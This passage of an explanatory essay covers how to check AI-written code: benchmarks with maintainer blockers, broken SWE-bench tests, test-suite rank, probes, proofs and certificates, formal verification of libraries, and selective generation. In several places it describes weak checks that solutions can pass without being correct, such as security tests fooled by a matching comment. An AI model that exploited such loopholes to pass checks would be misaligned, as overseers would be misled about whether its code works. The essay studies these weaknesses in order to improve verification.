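*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark by the coding company Cognition that tries to measure this standard. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. The criteria cover whether the change does what it should, whether it breaks anything else, whether it passes the project's automatic style checks, whether its own tests are meaningful, how much it alters, and how good the code is. The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, and a solution that fails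 any blocker scores zero.

One task asked for a new function to print warnings throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. Lu and colleagues also cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't have accepted.

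Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has 43% more blockers than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, the highest score at its release in October. Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. More blockers should lower scores, but the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average, so these drops don't show the effect of the added blockers alone.

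### Tests that reject correct programs

A test suite also requires a program to pass every check, so one bad test is enough to reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved these 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

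In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed before the tests could run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't include. One description covered a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three problems.

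OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, and 362 tasks weren't audited. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 tasks were also broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict. Others had tests that checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass, and human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

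Flawed tests also distort the measured performance of judges. If a tenth of the programs labelled faulty are really correct, a perfect judge will appear to miss 10% of the faults. If a judge wrongly rejects those programs, its rejections will count as correct.

Benchmark designers can check whether their tests accept wrong solutions or reject valid ones. Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, then write an unusual but valid solution to see whether the criteria rejected it. A language model can adapt the tests to a solution that differs in an unimportant detail, such as a function name. Wu and colleagues found that many existing security tests searched the program's text instead of observing what it did, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. They had experts rewrite the tests and checked that insecure code still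 failed when the secure lines were pasted in as comments.

### How many tests are enough

A program can pass most of its tests and still be faulty. In the MirrorCode benchmark, models rebuild existing programs without seeing the original code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, models typically pass at least 90% of the tests even when they fail to rebuild the program fully. If a program passes exactly 90% of a large collection of tests, it will pass all 20 tests in a random sample about 12% of the time.

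Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, calculate how many well-chosen tests are enough to catch a given collection of wrong programs. They put the results in a table with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, where a 1 means the program fails the test.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
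| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Column 3 is the sum of columns 1 and 2, so test 3 adds no information about these programs. The other three columns are independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the other two. The table's rank is the largest number of independent columns, here 3.

The tests in a largest possible set of independent columns always suffice, because every other column is a weighted sum of those columns. If a program passes all of these tests, its row has only zeros in those columns, and therefore in every other column too. So any program that fails some test in the table also fails one of these. By the same reasoning, two programs with different rows get different results on at least one of these tests.

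The rank is only an upper limit. In the example, tests 3 and 4 alone catch all four programs, although they don't distinguish program A from program B.

Luo and colleagues applied the method to programming-contest problems and kept 877 of them, with 9,347 wrong programs. The rank was usually below 20, and close to 30 for some problems. A few dozen well-chosen tests could therefore replace a much larger suite without missing any known wrong program. This suggests that people's mistakes on a given problem follow a limited number of patterns, which is encouraging for confirmation. But the guarantee doesn't extend to unknown faults, because the original table leaves out any wrong program that passes all its tests.

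Someone also has to find the right tests. Luo and colleagues tried combinations of models and methods on a selection of wrong programs that was harder by design, because it left out programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. The best combination caught 63% of the selected programs, even though it could use a correct solution to work out the right outputs. On a sample of 100 problems, another method caught nearly all of the wrong programs in the full collection but only just over half of the selected ones. The full collection contains many copies of the same easy mistakes, which can greatly inflate a fault detection rate.

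### Whether one classifier avoids the cost

A single classifier has one score and one threshold, so its developer can directly set the overall false alarm rate to 3%. But the classifier still has to detect one violation among many properties. If its information about each property is noisy, every additional property makes that harder.

As a model, suppose a classifier receives the scores from all ten checkers. The scores follow the same bell curves as before, and each faulty program has one fault, equally likely to be of any type. The classifier could judge a program by its strongest warning or by the sum of all ten scores. The table shows how each rule does on the two-way comparison suggested earlier for matched pairs of programs.

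| Classifier | Faulty programs caught, with 5% false alarms | Correct programs accepted, with 5% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| One property to check | 86% | 86% |
| Ten properties, strongest warning | 58% | 46% |
| Ten properties, sum of warnings | 22% | 22% |

Even the best possible way of combining the ten scores would do only slightly better than using the strongest warning. The second row also shows a real but modest gap in favour of detecting faults, but the larger effect of having ten properties is that both rates fall.

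Adding up the warning scores works badly because the noise in the nine irrelevant scores hides the one that matters. A linear probe also uses a weighted sum, so it would have the same problem unless an earlier layer of the language model had already picked out the strongest warning.

Training can make checking many properties easier if the real situation is simpler than this model. A few types of fault may account for most faulty programs, as the low ranks in the contest data suggest, and the classifier can then be trained mainly to detect those. One comparison can also cover many properties. If a judge works out the right output for an input, it can compare the program's output with that instead of checking separately for each possible error, although this wouldn't reveal a password check that leaks information through its timing.

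Sternfeld and colleagues provide some evidence on whether one score can cover two properties. They made small changes, often of a single character, to the wording of the CWEval tasks and had three models write programs for each version. They then used probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. Some probes predicted whether the program would work, and others whether it would both work and be secure. AUROC averaged about 0.70 for both, so predicting the two properties together was no harder than predicting one.

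The probes did much better on some weaknesses than on others, with an average AUROC of 0.857 for programs that an attacker could overload and 0.584 for one kind of weak encryption. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that whether the code will include a whole extra check is determined early, while a detail such as an encryption setting is determined only when the model reaches that point in the code. They trained a separate probe for each weakness, model and programming language, so a single score for all the weaknesses could do considerably worse.

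## When correctness can be proved

Successful tests and favourable verdicts only make it more likely that a program is correct. A proof can show that the program is correct for every input, and a machine can check the proof. The proof then serves as a certificate, which is extra information that lets a checker confirm a result quickly. Once someone has found a certificate, confirming correctness can be as quick and conclusive as showing a fault with a counterexample.

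Finding the certificate may still be very hard. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. This is practically impossible, but anyone who has the primes can confirm the answer in a split second by multiplying them.

A certificate can also confirm a claim about infinitely many cases. Zhou and colleagues mention the dual certificates of convex optimisation, which show that no solution is better than a proposed one. Suppose $x$ and $y$ can't be negative and must satisfy

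$$2x+y\le 4 \qquad\qquad x+2y\le 5$$

and someone claims that $x+y$ is never more than 3. Infinitely many pairs meet the conditions, so trying them in turn would never confirm the claim. The certificate is the instruction to add the two conditions. This gives $3x+3y\le 9$, so $x+y\le 3$ for every allowed pair. The claim has the same "for every input" form as the correctness of a program, and a single addition confirms it.

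### Checking a product without repeating the work

Some answers are easy to check even without a certificate. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices (square tables of numbers) in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ multiplications. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with about $3n^2$ multiplications. To test whether $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, the checker picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is right, the two are always equal.

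Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

where the last number in $C$ should be 50. With $r=(1,1)$, $Br$ is (11, 15) and $A(Br)$ is (41, 93), but $Cr$ is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With $r=(1,0)$, both sides are (19, 43) and the wrong product passes. Of the four possible columns, (0,1) and (1,1) expose the error and the other two miss it.

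A wrong product never has a better chance than this. Let $D=AB-C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a number other than zero somewhere, say $d_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$. The $i$-th number in $Dr$ is $d_{ij}r_j$ plus an amount that depends only on the other entries of $r$. Whatever that amount is, at most one of the two possible values of $r_j$ makes the total zero. Each test therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, and 20 independent tests all miss it with probability at most

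$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20}=\frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for repeating the work.

Random tests of a program are much weaker than Freivalds' check of a matrix product. Even a single wrong number in the product makes at least half of the possible Freivalds tests fail, while a faulty program may fail on only one input out of billions.

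The check confirms only one output, though. A program that multiplies one pair of matrices correctly may fail on the next pair. Someone who checks every product doesn't need to trust the program, but will discover a fault only when the fault causes a wrong answer.

A certificate for one output can also take a lot of computation to produce. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, creates a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor for producing replies with proofs, while checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 20 seconds. The proof confirms only that the model produced the reply, so a faulty program can also have a valid proof.

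### Which answer is easy to confirm

Whether confirming or refuting is easier can depend on the question. Consider this formula, in which $a$ and $b$ can each be true or false:

$$(a\lor b)\land(\lnot a\lor b)\land(a\lor\lnot b)$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". Making both $a$ and $b$ true satisfies all three conditions, as anyone can confirm by substitution. If we add a fourth condition, $(\lnot a\lor\lnot b)$, nothing satisfies the formula. We can show this by trying all four combinations of truth values, but a formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ combinations. A proof can be shorter. Here, the first two conditions together require $b$ to be true, and the last two require it to be false.

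| Claim | To confirm it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula can be satisfied | One satisfying assignment | A proof that none exists |
| The formula can't be satisfied | A proof that none exists | One satisfying assignment |

Proofs that no assignment exists can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ red or blue so that no three numbers with $x^2+y^2=z^2$ all have the same colour. For $n=7{,}824$, they found a colouring, a list of 7,824 colours that a computer can check almost instantly. They also proved that no such colouring exists for $n=7{,}825$, and that proof took up about 200 terabytes. Most researchers expect that some formulas have no short proof of any kind, but nobody has proved this.

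Engineers sometimes translate a program and its specification into a formula that can be satisfied only if the program fails on some input up to a certain size. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample, and confirming that the program is correct up to that size means proving that no such assignment exists. This fits the argument that one violation is enough to show that an output is faulty. But a single timetable without clashes confirms the claim that a school can have one, and refuting that claim means ruling out every possible timetable.

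### Solving and checking

A better-known asymmetry is between the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking a solution. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that AI is easier to train on tasks whose solutions are easy to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it.

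The difference in difficulty between solving a problem and checking a solution is separate from the difference between confirming correctness and detecting faults. In a completed sudoku, one repeated digit shows that the solution is wrong, while confirming it means checking all 27 rows, columns and blocks. Both are quick, so checking a sudoku is much easier than solving it, even though confirming a solution is hardly harder than refuting it. In an essay, one false statement shows that there is an error, but confirming that there are none means checking every statement.

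Wei also writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see whether photos load but not whether an attacker could read private messages, so "verify" here means little more than finding no obvious fault.

As Wei points out, people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or good tests in advance. Without these, a judge may need to be able to solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were better judges on problems of medium difficulty, but hardly better on easy ones.

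Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best uses for language models, because if a model invents an invalid step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

### Proofs that cover a whole program

Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and it returns $a$ if $a>b$ and $b$ otherwise. In the first case, $a$ is the larger number. In the second, $b$ is at least as large as $a$, so returning $b$ is right. These two cases cover every possible pair. For a program with a loop, a proof usually relies on an invariant, a rule that holds before and after every pass through the loop. In a program that adds up a list, for example, the running total equals the sum of the items read so far.

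Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq use a small core program, the kernel, to check every step of such arguments, including proofs much too long for people to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about infinitely many numbers. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion of them without settling the question. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed it a day after the announcement.

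Proving software correct used to take years of expert work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per working day.

Language models have greatly reduced the work needed for some kinds of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds varied inputs to part of a library. They turned each test's expected outcome into a formal property, Claude wrote a proof that the property holds for every allowed input, and Rocq's kernel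 checked the proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what the proofs cover.

| | Scope of the library proofs |
|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code) |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 MB |
| Programs | 239 fuzz-test entry points in the 123 libraries |
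| Assumptions | One thread, a self-contained program for RISC-V processors, a fixed amount of memory, and Linux behaving as the researchers modelled it |

There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ inputs under 64 MB, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. Claude found and fixed bugs during the work, so some of the proofs apply to a repaired version of the code.

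The cost isn't directly comparable with that of seL4, because the library proofs mostly rule out crashes and similar failures, while seL4's proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires. But OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a fuller property in at least one case, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to the published standard.

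If the checker and the assumptions are sound, only programs that meet their specification can have a checked proof, so a classifier that accepts only programs with such proofs never accepts a faulty one. But it rejects every correct program for which nobody has found a proof, and by the earlier argument from Turing's result, no method can find a proof for all of them. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of programs it couldn't prove correct, and some of those programs may well be correct. A counterexample search errs the other way, since every program it flags is faulty but it misses some faulty programs.

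### Where the difficulty goes

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. An image library that always returned a blank picture could still satisfy a requirement that it never crash. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write the specification before an AI system can prove anything, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

An Anthropic experiment suggests that much depends on knowing the right rule. Claude Mythos 5 searched four open-source projects for 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that is often unwritten. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per attempt, and a bug counted as found if any of them gave different results before and after the official fix. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports the results for two of the methods tested.

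| Method | Bugs found with the rule supplied | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |

The supplied rule was the one the bug broke, so it also indicated what kind of failure to look for. This probably accounts for some of the improvement. Still, someone who wants to prove a program correct has to find the relevant rules without knowing which ones it breaks.

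Even a detailed specification may not match what people want. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it conforms to a formal description of how Python behaves. Because the proof could not show that the description matched the Python people use, the researchers still had to compare the interpreter with standard Python on more than 1.7 million random programs. According to OpenNET, the results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the rest, roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases.

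Software outside the proof can fail too. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes had Claude attack a compression library with a machine-checked proof in Lean. In more than 105 million test runs over about 19 hours, Claude found a memory error in Lean's runtime, supporting software that the library needs but the proof didn't cover. Anthropic's library proofs avoid part of this problem by starting from the compiled program, so they would expose an error introduced by the compiler. But they still depend on the model of Linux, and they don't cover faulty hardware or programs that run several threads at once.

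### Accepting programs at a known error rate

When correctness can't be proved, a model can still decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2026) developed a method that keeps the share of faulty programs among the accepted ones below a chosen level. This guarantee is statistical and applies to the accepted programs as a group, so it doesn't prove that any particular program is correct.

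In its basic version, the method scores each program by the average log-probability that the model gave to its tokens, and accepts it if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Jeong and colleagues used problems with trusted solutions and generated many tests by fuzzing those solutions. If $k$ of the $m$ programs accepted at some threshold are faulty, the method requires

$$\varepsilon_E+U(k,m)\le\varepsilon$$

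where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate, $U(k,m)$ is an upper confidence limit on the true error rate, and $\varepsilon_E$ allows for mistakes in the test-based labels. It picks the lowest threshold that meets this condition, so as to accept as many programs as possible. With the default settings, the target error rate is 30% and the guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

On APPS, a collection of Python problems, 43.1% of GPT-4o's programs were faulty. The method accepted 33.7% of the programs, and 22.4% of those it accepted were faulty. These averages imply that it rejected about 82% of the faulty programs but also about 54% of the correct ones.

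The guarantee also depends on the base rate. On MBPP, only 29.4% of GPT-4o's programs were faulty, and the target error rate was 40%. The method met the target by accepting 99.6% of the programs, which left the error rate about the same.

"Correct" has an unusually weak meaning here. By default, a program counts as correct if it gives the right output on at least 65% of the inputs that the test generator produces. Seven passes in a row are enough to show this with 95% confidence, whereas showing that a program is right on at least 99.9% of inputs would take 3,000. On APPS the weaker definition made little difference, since the error rate was 22.7% by the usual pass-or-fail measure. The definition could matter much more for programs that fail only on rare inputs.

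Jeong and colleagues also assume that future problems come from the same source as those used to set the threshold. If users start asking for harder programs, the error rate among accepted programs can rise above the chosen level without warning. And the method needs a score that separates correct from faulty programs reasonably well. For CodeLlama, an older open model, no threshold could guarantee the 30% target.
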